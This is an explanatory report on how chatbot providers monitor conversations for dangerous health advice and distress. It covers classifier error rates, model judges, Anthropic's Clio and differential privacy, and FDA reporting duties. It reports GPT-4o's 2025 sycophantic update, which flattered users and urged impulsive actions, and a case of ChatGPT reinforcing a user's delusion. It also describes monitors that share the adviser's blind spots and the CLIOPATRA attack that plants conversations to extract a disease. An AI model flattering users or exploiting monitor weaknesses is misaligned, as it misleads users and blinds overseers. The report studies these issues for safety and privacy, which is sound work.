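The 20% row is probably more realistic for an automated check, because the classifier has already removed the easy cases. The harmless messages that remain are ones that look dangerous, such as a novelist's suicide scene or a nurse's question about overdoses. The second check also misses nine more dangerous messages, which lowers overall sensitivity from 90% to 81%. OpenAI acknowledges the trade-off in a footnote: "To get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives." *Recall* is another word for sensitivity.

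False alarms can also distort estimates of how common the danger is. The classifier in the example flags 1.009% of messages, about a hundred times the true share. An analyst who knows both error rates can correct for this by subtracting *f* from the flagged share and dividing by *s* − *f*, which gives the correct 0.01%. But if the false alarm rate were 0.99% instead of 1%, the same number of flags would mean that 0.021% of messages were dangerous, more than twice as many. Checking the flags by hand makes the estimate less sensitive to such errors, but reviewers then have to agree on which messages count as dangerous.

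False alarms also accumulate when a provider counts users instead of messages. With a false alarm rate of 1%, someone who sends 100 harmless messages a week has a 63% chance of at least one false flag, if the mistakes are independent. Bowen Wan, who sent more than 1,500 messages a week, would have received about 15 false flags a week. A provider therefore needs a rule for how many flags, and of what strength, it takes to count a user as at risk. OpenAI's estimates depend on such a rule, but it hasn't published one.

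### Finding out what the monitor misses

Reviewers can learn how many flags are false by reading some of them. Sensitivity is harder to measure because, as in a risk-weighted audit, the missed cases are hidden among the unflagged messages. To estimate sensitivity to within about six percentage points, reviewers would need roughly 100 dangerous messages found without the classifier's help. If 1 in 10,000 messages is dangerous, they would have to read about a million to find that many.

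It would take less work to test the monitor on dangerous conversations that came to light in other ways. Suppose that harm reports, lawsuits and hospital notes yielded 50 of them, and the monitor had flagged 20. Its sensitivity for cases like these would be about 40%, but might be different for cases that never reached a doctor or a lawyer.

Testers can also pose as users in danger. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes a test of OpenAI's parent alerts. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, and gets part of its funding from industry, including companies whose products it assesses. In August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, promising stronger protections. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* dates the testing from July 13 to August 17, the eve of the launch, and from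 August 25 into September.

The testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. Fowler (2026), a member of the team, writes in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that some of these conversations lasted up to an hour. The team received four alerts in all its testing, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics.

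If there were 12 accounts and each was an independent trial, a system that alerted parents in more than 22% of such cases would have less than a 5% chance of sending no alerts. But the accounts were not fully independent, because they were all new. OpenAI disclosed after the tests that alerts can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account. This delay could explain many of the failures, and it would matter less to a family that linked its accounts months ago. Fowler replies that the team also saw failures well after that period. Still, the tests provide much weaker evidence than the headlines suggest about what happens when a teenager first mentions suicide on an established account.

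Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the test's findings. The ratio of alerts to prompts doesn't measure sensitivity, because a conversation contains many prompts and a parent needs only one alert.

An alert can also arrive too late. Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* reports that alerts took at least 24 hours in a November 2025 test. One of the experts, Golin, wanted to know how many chats OpenAI flags and reviews each day, how many people do this work, and how long they spend on each chat. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes the team as tiny and unable to keep up.

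If 1.8 million people a week showed signs of suicidal planning and a reviewer spent five minutes on each, the reviews would take 150,000 hours a week, or the full-time work of 3,750 people. False alarms would add to that. OpenAI can manage with fewer reviewers because it needs a person mainly when it may ban someone, alert a relative or call the police, while everyone else depends on the automated response.

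### Distress in the user and mistakes in the answer

Most of this monitoring looks for signs of danger in what the user writes. Someone who is suicidal may say so, and someone with psychosis may write that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. These signs can be indirect or spread over weeks, but they are in the text for a classifier to find.

A conversation containing a fluent wrong answer may show no such signs. In the invented bowel cancer case, the man's question and the chatbot's answer are both calm, so a distress classifier would correctly find no distress. Detecting the failure would require knowing that bleeding at 52 warrants an examination and noticing that the answer didn't recommend one. If the man left out an important fact, such as a family history of bowel cancer, it would also require recognizing that the chatbot should have asked about it.

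Much of the bad advice in the earlier cases falls outside OpenAI's three published categories. As far as anyone knows, the man who ate bromide was not psychotic when he asked about chloride. Wan's constant worry was about a drug. A monitor for emotional reliance might have flagged her for sending so many messages, but that would probably have led to a suggestion to see friends instead of a warning about lamotrigine. The safety summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so they would not have been meant for her either.

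Some wrong answers can still be found by their wording. A provider could define a danger as "encourages someone to stop a prescribed medicine" or "advises hiding something from a doctor", and Wan's conversation would have matched both. New York's chatbot could have been checked for any answer that told employers they could take tips. But someone has to think of the danger first, often because it has already hurt someone. A less specific definition requires a monitor that can judge whether an answer is correct.

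### Models that grade models

Another language model can read millions of answers, and a person can then review those it marks as wrong. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, recommend this two-step process for hospitals, but insist that the judging model also needs testing and continuing oversight for each kind of judgement it makes.

OpenAI uses models as judges in its safety tests. On more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, automated grading rated the October 2025 version of GPT-5 as complying with the company's guidelines 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. This amounts to an 89% reduction in undesired replies. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found a reduction of only 39%. The two results can't be compared directly because the starting models differ. But OpenAI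 used the same guidelines to teach the model and to track its performance, so a high score partly shows that the model learned the criteria used to grade it.

A judge may also make the same mistakes as the adviser. Kellogg and colleagues point out that many models are trained on the same text in similar ways, so a weakness in one is a reason to check the others. In the tests of ChatGPT Health, for example, later models made mistakes on the same asthma case. A judge that treats a patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring would approve an answer that makes the same mistake.

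Suppose an adviser gives 1,000 wrong answers and the judge normally catches 90% of mistakes. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the adviser's, it misses 100. If half of the wrong answers come from a misconception the judge shares, it misses all 500 of them and 50 of the rest. It then catches 45% of the wrong answers, although a test on other people's mistakes would still show 90%.

A sample labelled by clinicians can reveal this. The clinicians would mark each of the adviser's real answers as safe or unsafe without seeing the judge's verdict, and researchers would compare the two sets of labels. The sample must include answers that the judge approved, since those contain the shared mistakes. It also needs enough failures on each topic, because a judge may be excellent on drug interactions but poor on asthma. If the clinicians disagree as often as OpenAI's did, at least two should label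 every answer and a third should settle the differences.

Providers can reduce the overlap by using a judge from another company or by giving the judge something the adviser did not have, such as the drug's label or the text of a law. Fortune (2025) reports that a man named Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, spent about three weeks in a paranoid delusion during conversations with ChatGPT and escaped it with help from Google's Gemini. Gemini may have done better because it was a different model, or only because it had no three-week history of agreeing with him. A judge that starts fresh with each conversation would have the second advantage even if it were another copy of ChatGPT.

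### The update that users liked

The best-documented failure to detect a problem in ChatGPT began on April 24, 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, which reached everyone the next day. The update made the chatbot *sycophantic*, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

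The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and more attention to user feedback. During training, a model writes answers, and scores called reward signals steer it towards answers that rate highly. OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

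Before releasing the new version, OpenAI ran its standard tests. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI then gave the model to a small number of users and compared their ratings and behaviour with those of people using the old version. The users seemed to like the new one. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the favourable test results and user data, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

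A larger trial would not have helped. Users tend to rate agreement highly, so the update's excessive agreement raised its ratings, and more ratings would only have made the company more certain that people liked it.

Users noticed within days. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of excessive flattery and even support for delusions. OpenAI spent two days watching early use and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the old version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

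There had been signs of trouble before this quick withdrawal. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a republished New York Times investigation, reports that in March OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. According to Khaleej Times' copy of the investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. It therefore could not easily tell whether the emails came from a few unusual people or represented thousands of others.

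A study of heavy users, published that same month, also had troubling findings. MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that safety researchers suggested nudging people to take breaks during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and the idea lapsed for months.

Even a crude monitor that often misjudged individual conversations might have detected the April change. Suppose that the update raised the share of sycophantic answers from 1% to 3%, and that a classifier caught half of the sycophantic answers and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. The share of answers it flagged would rise from 5.45% to 6.35%. Most flags would be false both before and after the update, but about 10,000 answers from each version would be enough to detect the rise reliably, based on the formula for comparing two groups. OpenAI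 could have collected that many during its small trial if it had been looking for sycophancy.

Detecting changes in rarer dangers takes far more data. If dangerous messages doubled from 1 to 2 in 10,000, the classifier with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false alarm rate would need about 20 million messages from each version to detect the increase. ChatGPT receives enough messages for that too, though a small trial might not.

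After the rollback, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user ratings look good. It also promised to give more weight to its expert testers and to let volunteers try some updates early. By October it was measuring signs of distress in real conversations. It also added mental health emergencies and emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models, and included both in its safety review of GPT-5.1. In February 2026, *An update on our mental health-related work* announced tests that simulate long conversations. Most of these measures take place before release, when testers can look only for faults they have thought of.

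### Whether to scan every conversation

Unlike the other methods, monitoring every conversation can work in time to prevent harm. An audit finds a bad answer weeks later and a harm report arrives after the injury, but a monitor can change the chatbot's next reply. Monitoring also covers people who have nobody else to notice that they are in danger. Wan rarely went out and kept her plan from her doctors, so scanning her messages may have been the only way to intervene every day. A scan that only changes the chatbot's reply also intrudes less than an audit, because nobody has to read the conversation.

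The intrusion grows when people read the flagged messages. In the example above, reviewers who read every flag from the classifier would see about 111 harmless messages for each dangerous one. A mistake can also have serious consequences if a parent or the police become involved. OpenAI's criteria for contacting the police are flexible and don't require a user to name a target, a method or a time. This makes sense, since people who plan violence may not spell it out, but it probably also leads to more false alarms.

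Users may confide less if they know they are monitored. A teenager who knows that ChatGPT can alert her parents might say nothing, or move to a service that doesn't monitor conversations. It is hard to know how often this happens, because monitoring can't detect the conversations that people avoid having.

Companies can also be tempted to use data collected for safety for other purposes. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some of these prompts contain sensitive personal information. This review is separate from monitoring for danger. A user might reasonably accept one and object to the other, so a provider should ask about each separately.

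On balance, automated scanning for signs of suicide and violence seems justified if it usually leads to a better reply and people read only a small, well-checked share of the flagged conversations. The case for sending every doubtful medical answer to a reviewer is weaker, because a provider could learn much of what it needs from a random sample or from privacy-preserving analysis, which looks for patterns without showing anyone the conversations.

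The public has to rely on OpenAI's account of its scanning. OpenAI defines danger, runs the detector, grades the replies and decides what to publish. It could improve its figures by narrowing a definition, without helping anyone. The company warns that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones, because its tools will change. It reported that replies falling short of its guidelines became 65–80% less common, but it did not report how common they had been.

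Even an honest company has some reason not to look carefully for danger. If it does, it will find more than a competitor that doesn't look, and lawyers can use the count against it, as they did with the 377 messages that OpenAI's systems flagged in Adam Raine's case. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing estimates that produced alarming headlines, and for a fairly frank account of the April update. If critics treat every such figure as an admission of guilt, other companies will have good reason to publish nothing.

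Outsiders could check the most important claims without running the monitor. OpenAI could publish each version of its definitions and, whenever one changes, apply the old and new versions to the same month of messages to show how much of any improvement comes from the change in definition. Independent clinicians could label a random sample of conversations from users who consent, and publish the detector's sensitivity and false alarm rate with margins of error. Testers could plant test cases on both new and established accounts, with OpenAI's permission but without telling it which accounts they used.

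## Learning from conversations without reading them: Anthropic's Clio and its successors

When a scan flags a conversation, a person may read it. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, built a system called Clio to study conversations in bulk, so that its analysts see only descriptions of large groups of them. A provider could use such a system to discover that its chatbot keeps giving the same bad advice, if enough people receive it.

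### What privacy law covers

People tell chatbots things they would otherwise tell only a doctor, but American law treats the two very differently. HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law, binds healthcare providers, insurers and the contractors that handle records for them. JD Supra's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health, Connecting Medical Records to Conversational AI* explains that OpenAI is none of these, so HIPAA does not apply to ChatGPT, even when users connect their medical records. The 21st Century Cures Act gives patients the right to move their records into such apps, but HIPAA then protects only the hospital's copy.

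Users depend instead on the company's privacy policy and terms of service, as MedCity News (2026) points out. In EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026), Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the privacy group, warns that OpenAI can change those terms at any time. HIPAA also lets a hospital review patients' records to improve its care without asking each patient for permission. Chatbot users therefore lack both HIPAA's protection and the routine quality checks it allows.

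European law is stricter. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids companies from processing a person's health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Truly anonymous data fall outside the GDPR, which gives companies a good reason to work with group totals. But a program has to process the original conversations to produce those totals, so the company still needs a legal basis for that step.

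Washington State, where Bowen Wan lived, has gone further than most of the US in protecting health data. Under its My Health My Data Act, a company needs consent to collect health data beyond what it needs to provide the service a person asked for. People can demand that a company delete their data, and they can sue. It is unclear whether searching old chats for unsafe answers counts as part of the service.

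The companies' promises are narrower than they may sound. In January 2026, OpenAI promised not to train its main models on conversations in ChatGPT Health, but that doesn't rule out people reading them. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* says that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations. That promise covers only Clio, and a small number of Anthropic's staff can still read conversations for other purposes, such as enforcing its rules.

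### How Clio works

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the system step by step. Suppose a man in a small town asks Claude whether he can skip his blood thinner before having a tooth out.

1. A small, cheap model reads the conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Each answer is a *facet*. Here it might be "asks whether to pause an anticoagulant before dental work". The model's instructions tell it to leave out names, places and other identifying details.
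2. Another program turns each facet into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and an algorithm groups facets whose numbers are close together.
3. The system drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate users.
4. A larger model reads a sample of facets from each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. A final model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.

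Clio then sorts the groups into broader categories, so an analyst can start with "health advice" and work down to "medicines before surgery". Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Analysts can learn only what the chosen facet covers. If it covers only what the user wanted, they can learn that many people ask about blood thinners, but not whether the answers were safe. To find failures, the small model would have to answer a question such as "Did the assistant tell the user to stop a prescribed medicine without asking a doctor?"

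### What it found

In a random sample of a million Claude conversations, the largest category was web and app development, at just over 10%. Clio was more useful for finding patterns that aren't visible in any single conversation. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam, and Anthropic banned the accounts.

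Anthropic also used Clio to check its safety classifiers. A model rated how concerning each conversation was, and the team looked for groups of conversations where the ratings and the classifiers disagreed. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a monster could do. They had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. A provider could use the same method to look for medical failures that its monitor misses.

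To test accuracy, the team generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics, and Clio put 94% of them in the right one of 20 categories. Its accuracy was 84% on a second set about harmful subjects. Staff also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the mistakes were in summaries of long conversations about several topics, which left some of the topics out. For example, a summary of a long chat about holiday plans could omit the user's mention of chest pain.

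These figures apply to topics. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against using them to support claims about how the model behaved, which the original work did not validate. If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however small. Ordinary legal guidance may be grouped under "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data also produce different groups. A group called "advises stopping medication" would therefore be a good reason to investigate, but its size would be a poor estimate of how often Claude gives that advice.

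### How well it protects privacy

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's privacy on 5,000 conversations. An automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. The auditor was reasonably reliable, having been right on 98% of a set of test examples, but the test did not include anyone trying to defeat the system.

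Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested whether an attacker could learn a patient's disease from Clio's group descriptions. They built a local copy of Clio and ran it on public chats mixed with invented medical ones. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and five symptoms, and planted specially written conversations among the chats. When the copy used Claude models and analysed 1,000 conversations, the attack revealed the disease of 26% of the targets, and every disease it named was correct. The share fell to 8% with 10,000 conversations and 2% with 100,000.

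Anthropic considers such an attack possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". The attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing when Anthropic would take its sample or what questions it would study, and the planted conversations would have to get through random sampling and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers who help design a study, or people they know, could have some of that information. One of the three researchers works at Google, which is developing a rival method, but the experiment can be judged on its own merits.

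Anthropic also hired a team at Imperial College London to try to identify users from real published results. In two weeks, the team could not identify anyone, but it did link one group to a popular open-source software project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially. The audit is reassuring about people who only read the results, but the team did not test what someone could learn by planting conversations. The risk seems small for most users and is greatest for someone with an unusual illness whose ex-partner or employer already knows the symptoms.

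### Differential privacy

Clio relies on models following instructions to leave out private details. *Differential privacy* instead uses random noise to provide a mathematical guarantee that a published result is almost as likely whether or not any one conversation was in the data. This means nobody can learn much about that conversation from the result.

A method satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for any two sets of data that differ by one conversation, no result is more than *e*^ε times as likely with one set as with the other. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

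Suppose a provider wants to publish how many conversations included advice to stop a prescribed medicine. One conversation can change this count by at most 1. The provider adds a random number from the *Laplace distribution*, which is highest at zero and falls by a factor of *e*^ε for each step of 1 in either direction. A change of 1 in the true count can therefore alter the probability of any published number by at most that factor.

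With ε = 0.5, the factor is about 1.65. If a woman's employer thinks there is a 50% chance that her conversation is one of those counted, the published number can raise that estimate to at most 62%, even if the employer knows about every other conversation.

The standard deviation of the noise is √2/ε, which is about 2.8 here. What this does to the count depends on how large it is:

- If the true count is 300, the published number will be between 294 and 306 about 95% of the time.
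- If the true count is 3, there is an 11% chance that the published number will be zero or less. If the true count is 0, there is also an 11% chance that it will be 3 or more.

The provider can therefore learn a lot from 300 cases and almost nothing from 3. Small counts are even less informative when the provider searches many topics, because the noise will produce a large count for at least one of them. If a provider checks 1,000 topics and wants at most a 1% chance of any false alarm, it can take a topic seriously only if the published count reaches about 22.

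The privacy protection also weakens with each question analysts ask about the same conversations. After ten questions, each with ε = 0.5, the total can reach 5, and *e*⁵ is about 148. Investigators usually need to ask several questions, since each answer suggests the next one, so they would have to ask fewer or accept more noise in each answer.

### Google's Urania

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to the whole process of grouping and describing conversations. The system adds noise when it forms the groups and again when it measures their size, and it skips groups that look too small. A model then chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes the group's description from the most common keywords without seeing any conversations, so it has no private details to reveal.

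The team compared Urania's results with those of a simplified version of Clio, which has no formal guarantee. The table shows how many of that version's topics Urania still found. Each ε is the sum of the ε values for the individual steps.

| Total ε | Share of topics found |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strictest. Liu and colleagues could not tell which topics had disappeared, but they suspect that the method systematically excludes some kinds of conversation. A language model asked to compare the descriptions chose Urania's 62–70% of the time. But when it scored them separately, both kinds averaged less than 1.4 out of 5, so this result means little. Readable descriptions of the common topics also would not help someone looking for a missing one.

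More data can ease this trade-off. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues ran Urania on 2.1 million conversations in which people used Google's Gemini to create or edit images. They kept the total ε at or below 0.04 and still obtained about 800 groups. They were studying viral pictures and product photographs, though, and dropped every group with fewer than 50 conversations.

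Urania protects individual conversations rather than people. For someone with ten conversations in the data, ε is ten times as large, so the heaviest users, such as Wan, would have the weakest protection. To give everyone with up to ten conversations the protection that the example above gives a single conversation, the provider would need ten times as much noise. Its standard deviation would be about 28, which would make a count of 30 cases almost worthless.

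### Which failures disappear

Clio drops small groups of conversations and Urania blurs them, so both tend to hide rare failures. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare but consequential patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse. But a failure that occurs in a small share of conversations can still affect many people.

Suppose a chatbot wrongly encourages people to stop an epilepsy drug in 1 of every 100,000 health conversations. A sample of 250,000 would contain two or three cases, and a minimum group size of 50 would remove them. A sample of 10 million would contain about 100. At Clio's 2024 prices, analysing the larger sample would cost about $4,900, a trivial amount for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

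Even then, the algorithm has to put the 100 cases in the same group. Because it groups conversations by subject, it is more likely to scatter them among thousands of epilepsy conversations in which the advice was sound. The provider would do better to have a model check each conversation for the failure and then count the cases. Noise with a standard deviation of 2.8 would hardly affect a count of 100, although the model's mistakes could easily outnumber the real cases.

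*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Google method that includes a partial version of this. The paper acknowledges that a private search for categories can miss uncommon ones, so the method also has a model suggest categories from its general knowledge. If that includes information about epilepsy, the model might suggest "stopping anticonvulsants" even when too few conversations mention it to pass the threshold, but it would be much less likely to suggest "replacing table salt with bromide".

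Large providers could therefore count failures they have already thought of with little loss of user privacy. New kinds of failure are harder to find until they have affected dozens of people. Small services may never reach the threshold. A wellbeing app with 5,000 users could give dangerous advice to 20 of them, and a system that reports only groups of 50 or more would not show it.

### Finding the people affected

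Suppose the provider does learn that about 100 people were told to stop their epilepsy drug. It can correct the model, but some of the 100 may still be following that advice. A pharmacy can phone the patients who received a faulty batch, but the provider has only a noisy total and doesn't know whom to contact.

Anthropic already makes an exception to Clio's privacy rules when it looks for people who break its terms. It turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. It could do the same to find users who received dangerous advice, and it has a stronger reason to find them than to find spammers.

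A provider might be able to warn people at risk without anyone seeing their accounts or learning who they are. Once the provider has a precise description of the failure, a program could find the matching conversations and add a correction to each: "An earlier answer about your medicine may have been wrong. Please speak to your doctor or pharmacist before changing the dose." Some people would get the message by mistake, so it would have to be worded carefully. Others would miss it because they never opened the chat again, but it would reach many of the people at risk.

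### Asking for permission

A provider can avoid much of this conflict by asking some users to let clinicians read their health conversations. If 10,000 people joined such a panel and each had 30 health conversations a year, reviewers would have the 300,000 conversations they need to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000. They could also phone members to ask what happened after a conversation. Recruiting that many people is realistic, since the Rutgers University panel had more than 70,000 members. In practice, a model would have to choose most of the conversations the reviewers read.

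As with linked medical records, people with something to hide would be less likely to join. Weighting the results by age and sex won't correct this, because nobody knows who those people are. Anthropic already does something related on a smaller scale. Participants in its research interviews agree to let it combine their answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude, but not to let clinicians read their chats.

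Users can also donate conversations after something has gone wrong. This is useful for investigating single cases, and Wan's parents in effect donated hers. Donated logs can't give a failure rate, because people choose which ones to hand over. Publishing them is also hard to undo. WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations, came from people who shared their chats in return for free access to OpenAI's models. Its curators have since removed several sensitive chats, but anyone who downloaded the collection earlier could still have them.

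### Analysis on the user's own device

Another option is to keep the analysis on the user's phone. *Whistledown* (McMurray and Tirmazi, 2025) describes a program that offers "best-effort" protection by replacing identifying details on the device before a message goes to the chatbot. The program would hide a name from the provider, but it doesn't look for bad advice.

A phone could also check the chatbot's answers itself and report only "yes" or "no" to a question such as whether the chatbot had advised stopping a medicine. To protect the user, it would sometimes report the wrong answer on purpose. To match the protection in the earlier example (ε = 0.5), it could report the true answer only about 62% of the time. The provider can correct for the false reports on average, but with a million phones its estimate would typically be off by about 2,000 cases, compared with about 3 if it collected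 the true answers and added noise once. Reporting from the phone would mean users didn't have to trust the provider with their true answers, but the provider could not detect a failure that affected 300 of them.

The phone could still warn its owner as soon as it detects dangerous advice, without reporting anything to anyone. That would protect some people, but the provider would not learn that its model needed correcting.

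### Access for outside researchers

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a 2026 pilot in which the company let three outside groups study its users' conversations through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each wrote their own questions and received results from about 250,000 conversations. They were free to publish findings inconvenient for the company.

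The Stanford team found that in more than half of the conversations, people handed over work that affected others or was hard to undo. This was most common when they wanted professional guidance, particularly legal or financial. The finding is independent evidence that the stakes are often high outside medicine too, but it doesn't measure how good the guidance was.

The researchers could not read any conversations, so they had trouble noticing when Claude had misunderstood a question. Anthropic's own staff reword their questions over several weeks, but the outside teams had to practise on WildChat, and some questions that worked there produced misleading groups when applied to real Claude users' conversations. Anthropic reviewed every group before release and altered or removed 2–3% of them, mostly because they described ways around its safeguards.

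This kind of access is valuable for independent research on how people use chatbots, but it doesn't solve the problem of finding rare failures, because outsiders see even less than the company does. It would help more to let a few vetted clinicians read a small random sample of conversations inside the provider's systems, with no way to copy anything. They could check whether Claude's judgements about unsafe advice were right, and everyone else could then rely on the group totals with more confidence.

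### Deleted and encrypted conversations

All these methods need a conversation to analyse. Paubox's *ChatGPT Health launches nationwide but medical records not HIPAA protected* reports that OpenAI deletes connected records within 30 days after a user disconnects them, but keeps chats until the user deletes them. If the man in the invented bowel cancer case had deleted his conversation after a week, nobody could have checked it when he was diagnosed nine months later. Users who asked about something embarrassing, such as blood in the toilet, are probably the most likely to delete their chats.

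In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, as possible evidence in The New York Times's copyright lawsuit, and the requirement lasted several months. Instead of keeping chats, a provider could save only a coded note of what kind of advice it had given, with the date and the model version. That would be enough to count failures, but if the note could be traced to a person, the right to deletion would probably cover it too.

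Some assistants prevent the provider from reading conversations. One is Confer, from the creator of the encrypted messenger Signal. The user's device encrypts each message, and only a sealed part of the server, called a *trusted execution environment*, can decrypt it. The model runs inside this environment and sends back an encrypted answer. The provider can't read the messages or the answers, so it can't scan or audit them, or search them for a failure that somebody reports.

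A safety program could run inside the sealed part, where it could improve an answer before it reaches the user and count failures. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier Google method in which a model summarises records in such an environment, which releases only totals with added noise. An encrypted assistant could use the same design, but its users would have to trust that nothing else gets out. Until then, outsiders can still test these assistants with scripted questions, and users can report harm and attach their own copy of the conversation.

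### Whether people say less when watched

Encrypted assistants are more attractive if people hold back when using unencrypted ones. In a similar test in 2014, Gale Lucas and colleagues at the University of Southern California had people talk about their lives to a virtual interviewer, telling some that a computer controlled it and others that a person did. Those who believed it was only a computer reported less fear of revealing things about themselves and showed their sadness more openly. In 2016 Jonathon Penney found that fewer people read Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance.

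Neither study involved people asking a chatbot for advice, and government surveillance is more frightening than being counted by Clio. But the first result suggests that users care whether a person sees what they say, which favours methods in which nobody reads the conversations. It also means that monitoring could make a chatbot's advice worse, because someone who leaves out her drinking in case a reviewer reads about it may get an answer that is unsafe for her.

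A provider could measure how much monitoring discourages people from sharing by showing a randomly chosen group of users a more prominent notice about who may read their chats. It would then check whether this group mentioned alcohol, sex or suicidal thoughts less often than other users. These subjects are common, so the provider could compare the two groups using only noisy totals.

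## Who has to look for failures under present rules: the FDA's 2026 discussion paper and existing duties

OpenAI and Anthropic search their users' conversations for problems largely by choice. In the United States, a company whose software gives health advice has a continuing duty to report injuries mainly if the software is a medical device. The makers of general chatbots say their products are not medical devices.

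### When advice makes software a medical device

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA can infer that intention from advertising and other statements as well as from the label. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes the agency's position that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices" (GenAI is generative AI, which produces content such as text or images). The same model could therefore be a device in an app for managing diabetes but not in a general chatbot that answers the same question about insulin. OpenAI states in its terms that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment, which helps it argue that ChatGPT is not a device.

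The FDA issued guidance in January 2026 that leaves much health software unregulated. Under one document, on general wellness, the agency does not intend to regulate low-risk products that encourage sleep, exercise or other healthy habits. The new version extends this to some wearables that estimate blood pressure, as long as their makers don't sell them for diagnosis. It would cover a chatbot that suggests a bedtime routine, but not one that its maker promotes as able to tell indigestion from a heart attack.

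The other document covers decision support. Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals, provided they can review the basis for each recommendation and don't have to rely mainly on the software. The exemption doesn't cover chatbots that advise the public. On paper, the FDA therefore has a stronger claim to regulate software that recommends a dose to a patient than software that recommends the same dose to a doctor. In practice, the patient's chatbot often falls outside the FDA's authority because its maker says it isn't meant to recommend doses.

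Some software, such as medication reminders, falls in between. The FDA often uses "enforcement discretion" for these products, which means it doesn't expect their makers to register them or submit them for review (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025).

Few generative AI products have gone through FDA review. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* reports that none of the roughly 1,450 authorised AI devices appears to use generative AI. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, counts one, a system from UpDoc, cleared in December 2025. The counts may differ because of definitions, since UpDoc's system uses a language model for the conversation and a fixed protocol behind it. On either count, almost none of the health advice people get from AI comes from a product the FDA has reviewed.

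### What a device maker has to report

A device maker generally has 30 days to tell the FDA after learning something that reasonably suggests its product may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. If the company has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm, it has five working days to report. It must also keep a file of complaints and investigate them, and FDA inspectors can ask to see the file.

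If ChatGPT had been a medical device when Bowen Wan's parents sued, OpenAI would probably have had to send the FDA a report within 30 days, even while disputing that the chatbot caused her death. None of these duties apply to a general chatbot, so the company can keep a complaint in its own files.

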